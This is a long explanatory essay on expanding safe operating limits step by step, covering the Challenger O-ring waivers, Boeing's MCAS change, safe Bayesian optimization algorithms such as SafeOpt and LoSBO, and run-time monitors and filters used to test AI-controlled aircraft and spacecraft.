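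A rule that stops the programme until someone explains an anomaly can be a weaker protection than it seems, because the stop can be waived. NASA's rules kept a launch constraint in force until engineers had solved the problem or could show that it would not happen on the next flight. But Mulloy, who imposed the constraint, could also waive it. He told the Commission that he used each flight review to check whether the latest damage was still within NASA's experience. The Gulfstream G650 team had also carried on after two rolls that it had not properly explained.

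A rule to stop flying after any anomaly would have grounded the shuttle almost permanently, because many parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission. NASA did stop flying for some faults, such as a cracked fuel duct, sometimes for months. It had to sort serious problems from minor ones, and its sorting drifted because a problem that had done no harm several times came to look minor.

A rule based on what would happen if the joint failed would have classed the 1984 erosion as serious, however many flights had gone well. In December 1982 NASA had classified the joint as one whose failure could destroy the shuttle, with no backup it could fully rely on.

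### The outer boundary

A test programme has a design envelope to work towards and a finite list of test points, and going further requires a new plan. The shuttle's flights had no such endpoint. NASA declared the shuttle operational after four flights, although the Commission later recommended that NASA treat it as permanently experimental. In effect, the shuttle's operational envelope had grown larger than its demonstrated one.

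Before Challenger, the coldest joint at any launch had been at 53°F. Challenger's was at 31°F, a large step in a variable that nobody was changing in stages. In Thiokol's bench tests, an O-ring at 75°F lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds when the gap opened. At 50°F, it had still not regained contact after ten minutes.

The flight record also linked cold weather to O-ring damage. All four launches at 63°F or colder had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or warmer. The night before the Challenger launch, managers looked only at the flights with damage, which show no such pattern on their own.

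Engineers warned about the cold, but they did not have enough data to persuade managers that the launch was unsafe, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts. In a flight test, the lack of data at 31°F should itself be a reason not to fly at that temperature.

A team can know only the boundary that its model describes, and the aircraft's actual boundary may be different. The AW609 and the Bell 525 both broke up in conditions where their teams had expected them to be controllable.

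### A body outside the project

NASA's flight readiness reviews had four levels and, in Vaughan's account, were adversarial and open to everyone. They still ratified the decision to fly despite O-ring damage, because senior reviewers depended on the project's own analysis. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that an organisation's structure can hide how serious a problem is even if nobody conceals anything. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the two highest levels did not know about the launch constraint or its six consecutive waivers. No one invited a safety representative to the teleconference on the eve of the launch.

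The Commission recommended a safety office with its own funding and direct authority. NASA created the office, but its research centres kept their own safety staff, who were funded by the activities they oversaw. After Columbia, the Board asked for a separate technical authority with independent funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule.

The Air Force safety boards described earlier are also vulnerable to this problem, because they work largely from documents the test team wrote. To challenge the team's analysis, an outside body probably needs the raw data and the means to run its own tests. It also has to inspect often enough. NASA had an external safety panel, but it inspected only occasionally.

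### The 737 MAX trim function

Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic trim function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It tilted the horizontal tail to lower the aircraft's nose when the angle of attack became too large. Boeing first designed it for hard turns at high speed. That version could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees, and it worked only if the load factor was also high.

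In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds near the stall. It raised the limit on tail movement to 2.5 degrees and removed the load-factor condition. Engineers allowed the larger movement because the tail produces less force at low speed and has to tilt further for the same effect. But one faulty angle-of-attack sensor could now trigger MCAS in ordinary flight. This contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

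The approval remained in place even though the change made the function it covered four times as powerful. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training told the inspector general that they did not.

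The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested in a simulator how pilots would react to an unintended MCAS movement, but without the other warnings that a failed sensor would set off. Pilots in the two accidents had to deal with the MCAS movement and those warnings together.

The 2.5-degree limit was also less strict than it looked, because it applied to each activation separately. If a pilot trimmed the nose back up and the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS could move the tail again from its new position. On the Indonesian flight it activated more than 20 times. The redesign that the FAA approved in 2020 compares two sensors, activates only once for each event and lets the pilots overcome it by pulling on the control column.

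### What can be built in

Some of these differences can be built into a programme. The plan can set a last test point, and an approval can list the quantities it covers and lapse when one of them changes. If approvals had lapsed this way, the change from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees would have sent MCAS back to the certification engineers, even if nobody at Boeing had thought it dangerous. A programme can also put someone who does not need the next flight to go ahead in charge of lifting stops, and treat missing data as a reason to wait.

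Other differences depend on people, who have to choose which variables to step through, decide whether an explanation is good enough, and tell the outside reviewers about results that may delay the work. NASA had predictions, constraints and several levels of review, and people under pressure found reasonable-sounding reasons to get past each of them.

A fixed limit can't prevent this either, because a team can always rewrite it. But if the team keeps every earlier version, an outsider can see the limit moving without understanding the technology. The permitted erosion of the O-rings rose from zero to 0.090 inches, and Mulloy later cited tests in which a ring had sealed with 0.125 inches of erosion. Reviewers who plotted the limit and the damage for each flight would have seen both going up.

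## Can stepwise expansion carry a mathematical guarantee?

A computer program applies the same limit at every step, whereas a test team can persuade itself to move the limit. Machine learning researchers have written programs that enlarge a set of safe conditions one test at a time, with a proof that the tests will very probably never cross the limit if certain assumptions hold. The proof's usefulness depends on whether anyone can check those assumptions before the first test.

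### How SafeOpt enlarges a safe set

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced an algorithm called SafeOpt. It searches for the best setting of a system, such as the treatment that helps a patient most, while avoiding any setting whose result is below a safety threshold, h. The relationship between settings and results is unknown in advance, so the algorithm can only try a setting x and measure the result f(x), with some error.

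SafeOpt starts from a "seed set" of settings already known to be safe, such as speeds an aircraft has already flown. In each round, the algorithm fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to all the measurements so far. The model gives a best estimate μ(x) for every setting and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near the tested settings and grows further away. A formula called the kernel sets how similar the results of two nearby settings should be.

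The algorithm then puts an interval around each estimate, a certain number of standard deviations wide. The interval runs from the lower confidence bound, ℓ(x), to the upper confidence bound, u(x). If it is wide enough, the true result is very probably inside it.

To move outwards, SafeOpt also needs a limit on how fast the result can change, known as a Lipschitz constant and written L. The results of two settings a distance d apart can differ by at most L times d. The safe set in round t is

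Sₜ = {x′ : ℓₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for at least one x in Sₜ₋₁}

A new setting x′ therefore enters the set if the result at some setting already in it is high enough that x′ would still meet the threshold even if results fell as fast as possible between the two settings.

Finally, SafeOpt chooses which safe setting to test from two groups. The first contains "expanders", where a result as good as the upper bound would add at least one new setting to the safe set. The second contains settings that might turn out to be the best found so far. SafeOpt tests the setting with the widest interval across both groups, since a test there is the most informative.

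### A worked case

Suppose the setting is an aircraft's speed and the result is its damping ratio. The threshold is 0.030, and L is 0.0004 per knot. At 340 knots, the interval runs from 0.042 to 0.046. The lower bound is 0.012 above the threshold, which permits a step of 0.012/0.0004, or 30 knots. SafeOpt would probably test at 370 knots next, because that is the safe speed furthest from the data. A flight-test team would be more likely to test at 350 or 360 knots first.

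The measurement at 370 knots gives an interval from 0.034 to 0.038. The lower bound is now 0.004 above the threshold, so the next step can be at most 10 knots. The rule shortens the steps as the margin shrinks.

If damping actually falls by 0.001 per knot beyond 370 knots, the 10-knot step lowers it by 0.010. At 380 knots it will be between 0.024 and 0.028, below the threshold even in the best case, although the algorithm followed its rule exactly. The aircraft would not flutter, because the threshold is well above zero. A cautious threshold therefore gives some protection against a wrong L.

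In the earlier flutter example, an L of 0.0004 could be too low, even though it exceeds the steepest measured fall in damping, about 0.0003 per knot between 300 and 380 knots. The quadratic curve through the same three measurements predicts a fall of nearly 0.0005 per knot over the next 40 knots.

SafeOpt takes L as given and does not check it against the data. A team could add this check and stop if two measurements differed by more than L and the measurement error allow. But with errors of up to 0.002 in each measurement, the aircraft would typically have to fly about 7 knots past 370 before the data ruled out an L of 0.0004. By then, damping would have fallen from 0.036 to about 0.029.

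### What the theorem guarantees

Sui and colleagues prove their theorem under four assumptions:

- Every setting in the seed set is safe.
- The result never changes faster than L.
- The squared norm of the function f is at most a known number, B. The norm is, roughly, a measure of how large and how wiggly the function is by the standards of the chosen kernel.
- Measurement errors average zero, whatever has happened before, and never exceed a known size.

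The interval must also extend √β standard deviations either side of the estimate, where

βₜ = 2B + 300γₜ log³(t/δ)

Here δ is the probability of failure that the user accepts, and γₜ measures how much t measurements could reveal about the function.

With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every setting that SafeOpt tests is then safe. After a finite number of tests, it also finds a setting whose result is within a chosen tolerance ε of the best result it could safely reach. Halving ε takes at least about four times as many tests, and a larger reachable set also requires more tests.

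The failure probability covers the whole series of tests. This is a much stronger guarantee than a 1 per cent limit on the risk of each test, which would allow a 63 per cent chance of at least one unsafe result in 100 independent tests.

The guarantee requires a very wide interval. With δ at 0.01 and γ at 1, the formula gives at least 171 standard deviations on either side in the first round. Few practical systems could start exploring with intervals that wide.

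SafeOpt performed as its theory predicted in the 2015 experiments, although partly because the conditions suited it. Sui and colleagues drew 100 random functions from the same kind of Gaussian process that the algorithm uses as its model, and estimated L from similar functions. SafeOpt very rarely tested anything unsafe, while a standard algorithm with no safety rule did so regularly. The results were similar with film ratings and with recorded data from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries.

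### Expanding first and optimising later

SafeOpt alternates between enlarging the safe set and looking for the best setting inside it. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduced StageOpt, an algorithm that separates the two jobs. The first stage tests only expanders, until the remaining uncertainty about them is small enough. The second stage looks for the best setting in the enlarged set. This order is closer to flight testing, where a team usually clears a region before measuring performance there in detail.

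StageOpt also allows several safety measures, each with its own threshold and L, and a setting has to pass all of them. In simulations on a 25-by-25 grid of settings, it enlarged the safe region at least as quickly as SafeOpt and found good settings sooner.

The researchers then used StageOpt with a tetraplegic patient to find patterns of spinal cord stimulation that would help the patient grip. A 32-channel electrode delivered the patterns in 564 trials over 10 weeks. The algorithm never tried an unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that it had reached the whole safe region after 300 to 400 rounds, and after about 400 its patterns did better than the best one the physicians had chosen.

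This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one real person, and a record of no unsafe patterns is stronger evidence if many of the available patterns were unsafe. StageOpt also assumes that the response to a given pattern stays the same, whereas rehabilitation is meant to change the patient. Flight testers have a similar problem when parts of an aircraft wear during the tests, as the X-29's canard seals did.

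### Enlarging a controller's region of stability

SafeOpt treats each test as a separate trial. A moving machine is harder to test safely, because one bad action can put it in a state from which it can't recover. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by enlarging a controller's region of attraction, a set of states from which the controller always brings the machine back to its target without letting it leave the set on the way.

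The proof uses a Lyapunov function, v, which works like the height of a ball in a bowl. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If every action the controller takes lowers v, the machine must eventually reach the target. For a mechanical system, total energy is often a good choice for v.

The machine's behaviour is partly unknown, so the method combines a physical model with a Gaussian process that learns the model's errors. It then checks a grid of states. At each one, the upper bound on the next value of v must be lower than the present value by more than a constant times the grid spacing. This margin covers the states between grid points. For example, if v is 1.00, the spacing is 0.01 and the constant is 5, the upper bound must be below 0.95. The proved region extends to the highest level of the bowl up to which every grid point passes.

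The algorithm collects data only where the machine will stay inside this region after the action. New data reduce the uncertainty, so more states pass the check and the region grows. The researchers prove that, with high probability, the estimated region always lies inside the true one.

The method was tested on a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to balance upright. The motor was too weak to bring the rod back upright once it tilted past a certain angle, and the initial model had too low a mass and no friction. The controller was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each. After 50 data points, the proved region had grown considerably but was still inside the true one, and the pendulum had never fallen.

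The experiment did not use the full guarantee, though. The theoretical intervals would have slowed learning, so the researchers fixed the width at two standard deviations. They acknowledge that this gives a high probability of safety for each state separately but not for all states together. A region of attraction depends on all its states, because the machine may pass through any of them on its way back.

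### How the guarantee depends on guesses

Other groups did the same as Berkenkamp's. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation of SafeOpt or its variants they knew of had replaced the theoretical width with a rule of thumb, usually two, three or four standard deviations. The theorem then no longer applies, although people may still call the algorithm provably safe.

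To measure the effect, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on each function. The L they supplied was about 10 per cent above the true value, so any violations came from the confidence intervals:

| Version | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
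| SafeOpt, two standard deviations | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm assumed to be 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, correct norm of 10 | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, norm assumed to be 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

Performance is the share covered of the distance from the safety threshold to the true maximum. The user had accepted a 1 per cent chance of failure. On the worst function, the rule of thumb led to unsafe tests in 2,862 of 10,000 runs, and the wrong norm did so in 1,338. The average failure rates are much lower, and with the wrong norm the average is within the accepted 1 per cent. But someone testing a real system can't tell whether it resembles the worst function.

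Using the correct norm prevented every violation but kept almost a third of the runs from starting. Newer formulas give much narrower intervals than the one from 2015, but they still add the norm to the number of standard deviations. A function with a norm of 10 therefore needs an interval of more than 10 standard deviations on each side.

Guessing high therefore has a serious drawback, and Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) point out in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that nobody knows what would count as high. Mathematicians have several exact expressions for the norm, but none of them lets an engineer calculate it from ordinary engineering knowledge. An engineer may know how much a motor's speed can change per volt but would have no similar sense of the norm of that relationship. The paper concludes that it is not yet possible to ensure that algorithms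 of this type are safe in practice while they depend on the norm.

Their alternative, LoSBO, leaves the norm out of the safety rule. It needs only L and a limit, E, on the measurement error. After measuring y at a setting x, it admits any setting x′ for which

y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

The proof is that the true result at x is at least y − E and can fall by at most L times the distance from x. In the worked case, a measurement of 0.036 with an error of at most 0.002 permits the same 10 knots as before. The Gaussian process is still used to choose where to test next, but a bad model can only waste tests, not make them unsafe. If L and E are right, the guarantee is certain, not just probable.

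LoSBO can still produce false alarms, because a safe result close to the threshold may be measured as below it. Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling E to avoid this, which in the worked case would shorten the step from 10 knots to 5. LoSBO also loses SafeOpt's guarantee of finding the best reachable setting, but it did so well in the experiments that the loss may not matter much in practice.

The last row of the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experiment used a value of L calculated from the true function, so the proof already ruled out violations. The experiment does not show what happens when someone guesses L too low, as in the step from 370 to 380 knots.

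Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers at least understand L and can derive it from physics or a detailed simulation. This is an advantage, since people can debate a slope and look for evidence about it. But a simulation gives a valid L only if it includes the steepest changes, and the AW609's simulator would have shown no sign of the oscillation that destroyed the aircraft.

### Estimating the norm from data

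Another response is to keep the norm and estimate it during the tests. *PACSBO* (2024) took this approach, and Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) developed it further in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*. Their algorithm generates many random functions that agree with the measurements so far, calculates the norm of each, and takes one of the largest as its bound. As measurements accumulate, the random functions differ less from one another and the bound tightens.

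A stricter guarantee on the bound requires more random functions. By the paper's formula, 64 functions are enough for 99 per cent confidence that the bound holds with a probability of at least 90 per cent. If the confidence intervals have a 1 per cent chance of failing, the overall probability of staying safe is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 per cent.

Tokmak and colleagues also need no separate L, because the norm and the kernel together limit how fast a function can change. They use smaller, local norms where they can, so a region where the function changes quickly does not slow exploration elsewhere. They tested the algorithm on robot simulations and a real inverted pendulum, and report better safety and performance than SafeOpt with a guessed norm.

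Their proof also assumes that the norm of the real function comes from the same random draw as the norms of the generated ones. The user decides how to generate these functions, including how large their components can be. If the real function is rougher than the functions this procedure tends to produce, the bound may be too low. The user still has to make a guess, but about the procedure instead of the norm. That guess may be more reasonable, but it is also harder to notice.

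*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) also estimates the norm from samples. In one example, it derives an error bound for a curve through 50 data points and verifies the bound on a fine grid. This is a sensible test of the mathematics, but a team expanding an envelope can't run the same check, because it would have to measure the function at points it doesn't yet know to be safe.

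The difficulty applies to any method that learns its limits from data. Two functions can agree at every tested setting and differ just beyond the last one. An estimate of L or the norm from inside the safe set is useful outside it only if the function behaves similarly there. This assumption is often doubtful near the edge of a flight envelope, where damping can drop suddenly.

### Gaps between safe regions

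Even with perfect constants, these algorithms can't reach every safe setting. Suppose the damping ratio is above 0.030 up to 400 knots, falls to 0.025 between 400 and 430, and then recovers. SafeOpt never gets past 400, because admitting a speed above 430 would also admit the unsafe speeds in between, and a correct L rules that out.

A second variable sometimes provides a route around the unsafe band. If the band disappears at higher altitude, the algorithm could test settings at increasing altitude, then at increasing speed, and then at lower altitude on the far side. Otherwise, the best setting it finds may be much worse than the best one that exists, which is why Sui and colleagues guarantee only the best reachable result. A narrow passage can also stop the algorithm. If damping there is 0.031 and the measurements are accurate only to 0.002, it can't establish that the passage is safe.

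*GoSafe* (2021), an extension of SafeOpt, searches for the best setting even when it lies in a separate region. It uses a backup controller that can take over if a trial starts to go wrong. Because it relies less on predicting a safe result and more on recovering from a bad one, it suits a robot arm better than a wing that may flutter.

### The cost of more variables

SafeOpt has to compare settings on a grid. With 50 values for each variable, two variables give 2,500 settings, but six give more than 15 billion. Fiedler and colleagues say such algorithms are impractical above about three variables. Berkenkamp and colleagues have the same problem with the grid they use to check stability, and suggest making it finer only where necessary.

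LoS-GP-UCB, a variant of LoSBO, avoids the grid. Each test certifies a ball of settings around the tested one, and the algorithm searches inside these balls directly. This makes the calculation much easier but does not reduce the number of tests needed to cover a large region. If every test certified a ball with a radius of 1, covering an interval of length 10 would take at least 5 tests. Covering a cube with sides of 10 would take at least 239, and a six-dimensional cube of the same width would take more than 190,000.

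SafeOpt can also admit settings directly from their confidence intervals, without using L. Sui and colleagues say this may work better in some applications, and it can certify more settings per test when the kernel describes the function well. But safety then depends entirely on the intervals, which in turn depend on the norm. With six variables and a limit of 50 tests, a team has to know in advance that most of the variables have little effect or that the function is very smooth.

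## How has the method been applied to aircraft and cars driven by AI?

A neural network that flies a fighter or drives a taxi has to react to far more variables than SafeOpt can handle. Engineers have mostly paired such networks with a run-time monitor instead of trying to prove them safe. The monitor is a separate, simpler mechanism that takes over when the vehicle comes close to certain limits. This lets a team start testing early, but the monitor protects the vehicle only from dangers it can measure.

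### A fighter with over 200 limits

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School can program to handle like other aircraft. Upgrades in 2022 allowed it to run machine-learning software. According to The Air Current, an aviation news site, the upgrades did not change the aircraft's system of "safety trips", which was proven in the late 1990s. The system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a safety trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it over to a human safety pilot on board. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that things still seem to go badly at first and then slowly improve.

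Gray called the AI pilots "completely unproven robots", yet he said every test counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16. The school could say this without knowing how the AI would behave, because of the safety trips and the safety pilot.

The AI pilots came from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began in 2019. The team opened up harder conditions in roughly this order:

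| Date | Opponent | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator | Won simulated dogfights |
| December 2022 | Computer-generated aircraft | Flew the X-62A in dogfight manoeuvres |
| September 2023 | F-16 with a human pilot | Defensive manoeuvres, then offensive ones, then nose-to-nose passes |
| April 2026 | T-38 jet, tracked by a live infrared sensor | Intercepted it 27 times in eight flights |

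The team had planned to fly small-scale aircraft between the simulator and the full-size jet. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) quotes the programme manager, Ryan Hefron, as saying that the X-62A let them skip this phase and save a year or more. He also said the aircraft's behaviour differed in some ways from the simulations, as the team expected, but caused no major problems. The team could drop this step from its build-up because the safety trips would limit the damage if the simulations were wrong.

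The Air Force Research Laboratory counted 12 AI flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, split between ACE and its own programme for longer-range combat. ACE had made 21 test flights by September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights. That averages nearly 5,000 lines per flight.

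In an ordinary envelope expansion, changes on this scale would invalidate much of the earlier evidence. The X-62A team could accept them because the safety trips did not change. The Air Force Research Laboratory says its engineers could update an agent after a flight and fly it again within hours without airworthiness problems. The flights therefore produced evidence about the monitor and the test procedure, but much less about any one version of the AI.

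In the nose-to-nose passes, the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart. A safety pilot could hardly have corrected a wrong turn at that distance, so it mattered that the tests started with defensive manoeuvres.

Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. DARPA also said that the AI broke none of the training rules that human pilots follow, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. These are good results from a small sample. Even if all 21 flights had been dogfights with identical software, the absence of interventions would be compatible with a true intervention rate of up to about 13 per cent per flight, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

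DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) says that the combat tests continued in 2024. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A still had no real-world sensors for the AI to use and did not face uncooperative opponents.

In the April 2026 tests, called HAVE HEAT, the AI used infrared tracking data from a pod on the aircraft to intercept a real T-38. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that earlier tests used simulated data because real sensor data are noisy and incomplete, and engineers try to test one problem at a time. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), a press release about the company's own software, reports 27 intercepts, but that count does not show how close the AI came to misreading the data.

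A parallel series of tests, HAVE HOLIDAYS, put another company's AI agent on the aircraft and tried "enhanced safety rules" meant to keep autonomous aircraft within user-set limits, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The next upgrade will add a radar, more sensors and data links.

### Correcting a command near the limit

A safety trip protects the aircraft but ends the test. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter called Guardrails that gradually changes a pilot's commands near a limit and leaves them alone elsewhere.

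The filter needs a backup manoeuvre, such as pulling up into level flight, and a function h that is positive when the aircraft is within its limits. Many times a second, a computer predicts what would happen if the backup manoeuvre started immediately. It then calculates

h_I(x) = min { h_b(φ(T, x)), the lowest value of h(φ(θ, x)) for θ from 0 to T }

Here x is the aircraft's present state, and φ(θ, x) is its predicted state θ seconds into the manoeuvre. The first term shows whether, after T seconds, the aircraft reaches a condition it can hold safely from then on. The second term is the smallest margin during the manoeuvre. If h_I is zero or more, the backup manoeuvre will still work.

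Suppose, with invented figures, that an aircraft must stay above 10,000 feet and its backup manoeuvre can slow its descent by 20 feet per second every second. If it started the manoeuvre at 12,000 feet while descending at 200 feet per second, it would lose 1,000 feet and level off 1,000 feet above the limit. If it were descending at 300 feet per second, it would lose 2,250 feet and end up 250 feet below the limit. A monitor that checked only altitude would react too late in the second case, because the aircraft would still be 2,000 feet above the limit when it could no longer level off in time.

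As the margin shrinks, the filter mixes more of the backup manoeuvre into the pilot's command. A parameter λ sets the mixture. At 0 the pilot's command passes through unchanged, and at 1 the backup manoeuvre replaces it.

Singletary and colleagues tested the Guardrails filter on the X-62A in 14 scenarios over five flights. The limits covered g-forces, maximum and minimum altitude, and the edges of a permitted area. A human pilot tried to break these limits, and the filter prevented it every time. The flights did not show how the filter would interact with a neural network, which might respond oddly when its commands have less effect than they did in training. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had combined a related filter with a neural network, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

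The guarantee also depends on the computer's model of the aircraft. If the real aircraft pulls out of a dive more slowly than predicted, the filter will act too late. The AW609's control software failed because of the same kind of mistake. A safety trip relies less on prediction, so it makes sense to keep the trips as a backup to the filter.

### A hazard analysis of a neural-network wingman

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) looks for gaps that could remain between the layers of protection in a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. A neural network would fly an aircraft into formation with a lead aircraft flown by a human. A filter would prevent collisions and keep the network's aircraft inside a permitted area, or geofence. That aircraft would also have safety trips and a safety pilot.

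The method starts with losses that nobody will accept, such as a death or a damaged aircraft, and works back to the hazards that could cause them. The researchers listed six:

- The aircraft comes too close to another aircraft or the ground.
- It goes out of control.
- It leaves its permitted airspace.
- It manoeuvres so hard that it harms the pilot or the structure.
- It loses the test data.
- It fails to carry out the planned test.

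They then drew a diagram of every command and measurement that passes between the people, computers and aircraft. For each one, they asked what would happen if it were missing, given at the wrong time or in the wrong situation, or continued too long or stopped too soon. For example, the filter might correct a dangerous turn too late, or correct a safe turn and put the aircraft in danger. They wrote a safety requirement for each danger they found.

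The researchers found some practical omissions. A test could begin with the aircraft already so close to the geofence that no filter could keep it inside, so the system needs to check the starting position before the engineer switches on the network. People on board also needed more information about what the network and the filter were doing.

The protection would be divided like this:

| Danger | Protection |
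|---|---|
| Excessive angle of attack, sideslip, speed or load | Safety trips |
| Collision with the lead aircraft, or leaving the geofence | Filter, with the safety pilot as backup |
| Losing sight of the lead aircraft, flying in its wake, or moving abruptly close to it | Safety pilot |

The safety trips check only the aircraft's own state, so they would not trigger if it flew smoothly into the lead aircraft. The filter would not enforce the "soft" constraints in the last row, which are undesirable but sometimes acceptable to break. For example, crossing a wake quickly may be harmless, but staying in it can cause a loss of control. The researchers train the network to respect these constraints and rely on the safety pilot to handle any remaining violations, so the pilot has to know that the filter does not cover them.

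The filter's limits also need to lie inside those of the safety trips, or a sharp turn to avoid a collision could set off a trip and end the test. Hobbs and colleagues leave open how far apart the two sets of limits should be, and how many false alarms and missed dangers are acceptable.

In this design, the neural network and the filter both use the lead aircraft's reports of its own position, so a wrong report could mislead both at once. Both aircraft must check whether the reports are plausible, but a small error could pass these checks. The safety pilot's view out of the window is the most independent protection, so losing sight of the lead aircraft is more serious than its place among the soft constraints suggests.

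The team proposes a build-up for the protective filter as well as for the neural network. Tests of the filter begin with a scripted controller, whose dangerous commands are known beforehand. The team tests collision avoidance, then the geofence, then both together, before testing the neural network. The lead aircraft can be simulated at first. Have Raider, an earlier project on the X-62A, used an even more cautious step in which the automatic collision-avoidance system only recorded when it would have acted, and the safety pilot remained responsible for avoiding a collision.

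The analysis assumes that the pilots or ground crew will notice if conditions go beyond those the team foresaw. This is a large assumption, because the crews of the G650 and the Bell 525 did not recognise the danger in time.

### From simulation to orbit

A spacecraft has no safety pilot. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, describe a "trust gap": operators do not trust AI enough to let it fly, and it cannot earn their trust without flying. Their framework adds one part of the real spacecraft at a time:

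1. A simple simulation based on textbook physics, in which engineers can run thousands of tests.
2. A more detailed simulation of the particular spacecraft.
3. The AI on the real flight processor, connected to a simulated spacecraft.
4. The same processor connected to real control hardware, sensors or motors.
5. Robots or other equipment that imitate motion in space, mainly to test sensors and docking.
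6. A flight in orbit.

At every stage, the AI's commands must affect what it observes next. Replaying recorded data would test whether the software runs, but not whether a small mistake leads to a larger one.

The researchers tried this with a neural network that pointed a small satellite's sensor at a target while keeping it at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. They ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests on the flight processor and eight with control hardware. They skipped the robots because the AI did not have to interpret sensor images. In the processor tests, they found two problems that would have been harder to fix in orbit: the AI sent commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns, and there was an error in how it calculated those commands.

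In orbit, the satellite behaved much as it had on the ground. When the Sun came close to the target, the network turned the sensor away. About 1,250 seconds into the test, the sensor was more than 30 degrees off target, but it stayed far enough from the Sun. A separate "watchdog" program predicts the network's performance from its internal activity. The predicted performance had clearly declined from about 900 seconds, which would have given operators nearly six minutes' warning.

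The comparison with the ground tests is weaker than the model correlation on a test card. Engineers produced the simulated curves after the flight because they needed the satellite's real starting position, which they could not know precisely beforehand. This is a fair test of the simulation's physics, but to decide whether to stop a test, they would also need a range of acceptable results written down before the flight.

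Hobbs and colleagues argue that guardrails should modify an AI's commands near a limit instead of ending the test. The most useful data often come from near the limits, and a satellite may have only a short test period. An automatic switch to safe mode could use up that period even if a small correction would have been enough. Hobbs and colleagues left the results of their own guardrails for a later publication, so the case study supports the staged tests and the watchdog more than it supports this argument.

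The argument is reasonable when the limit is known and the AI approaches it for a known reason, but weaker when nobody understands why the AI gave the dangerous command. A filter could correct the same mistake a hundred times while the flight appeared to go well, much as the shuttle's backup defences hid damage to its seals. A team that uses such a filter should record every correction, compare the total with the number it predicted, and stop expanding the envelope if the difference is too large.

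### The part of the envelope given to machine learning

A team also needs to know which conditions the AI part of a vehicle is meant to handle, known as its operational design domain. The term came from the car industry, and *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) adapts it to aircraft. The paper starts with the conditions in which the whole aircraft has to work. Engineers assign some of these to a subsystem, then to the component that contains the machine learning, and finally to the learned model.

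Their example is a component that helps with take-off. Its range is narrower than the aircraft's flight envelope, and the model's range is narrower still:

| Range | Speed | Altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Component, as specified | Mach 0 to 0.4 | 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet |
| Learned model inside it | Mach 0 to 0.4 | Sea level to 15,000 feet |
| Component, as operated with heavy cargo aircraft | Mach 0 to 0.5 | 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet |

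The engineers had too little data from runways below sea level to train the model for them. The component must still work at those runways, so it has to recognise the low altitude and use another method. The cargo aircraft pose a different problem because they are heavier and often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If nobody noticed this before the aircraft entered service, the component would operate outside its specified range on routine flights. This would be a silent extension, even though the aircraft stayed within their own flight envelope.

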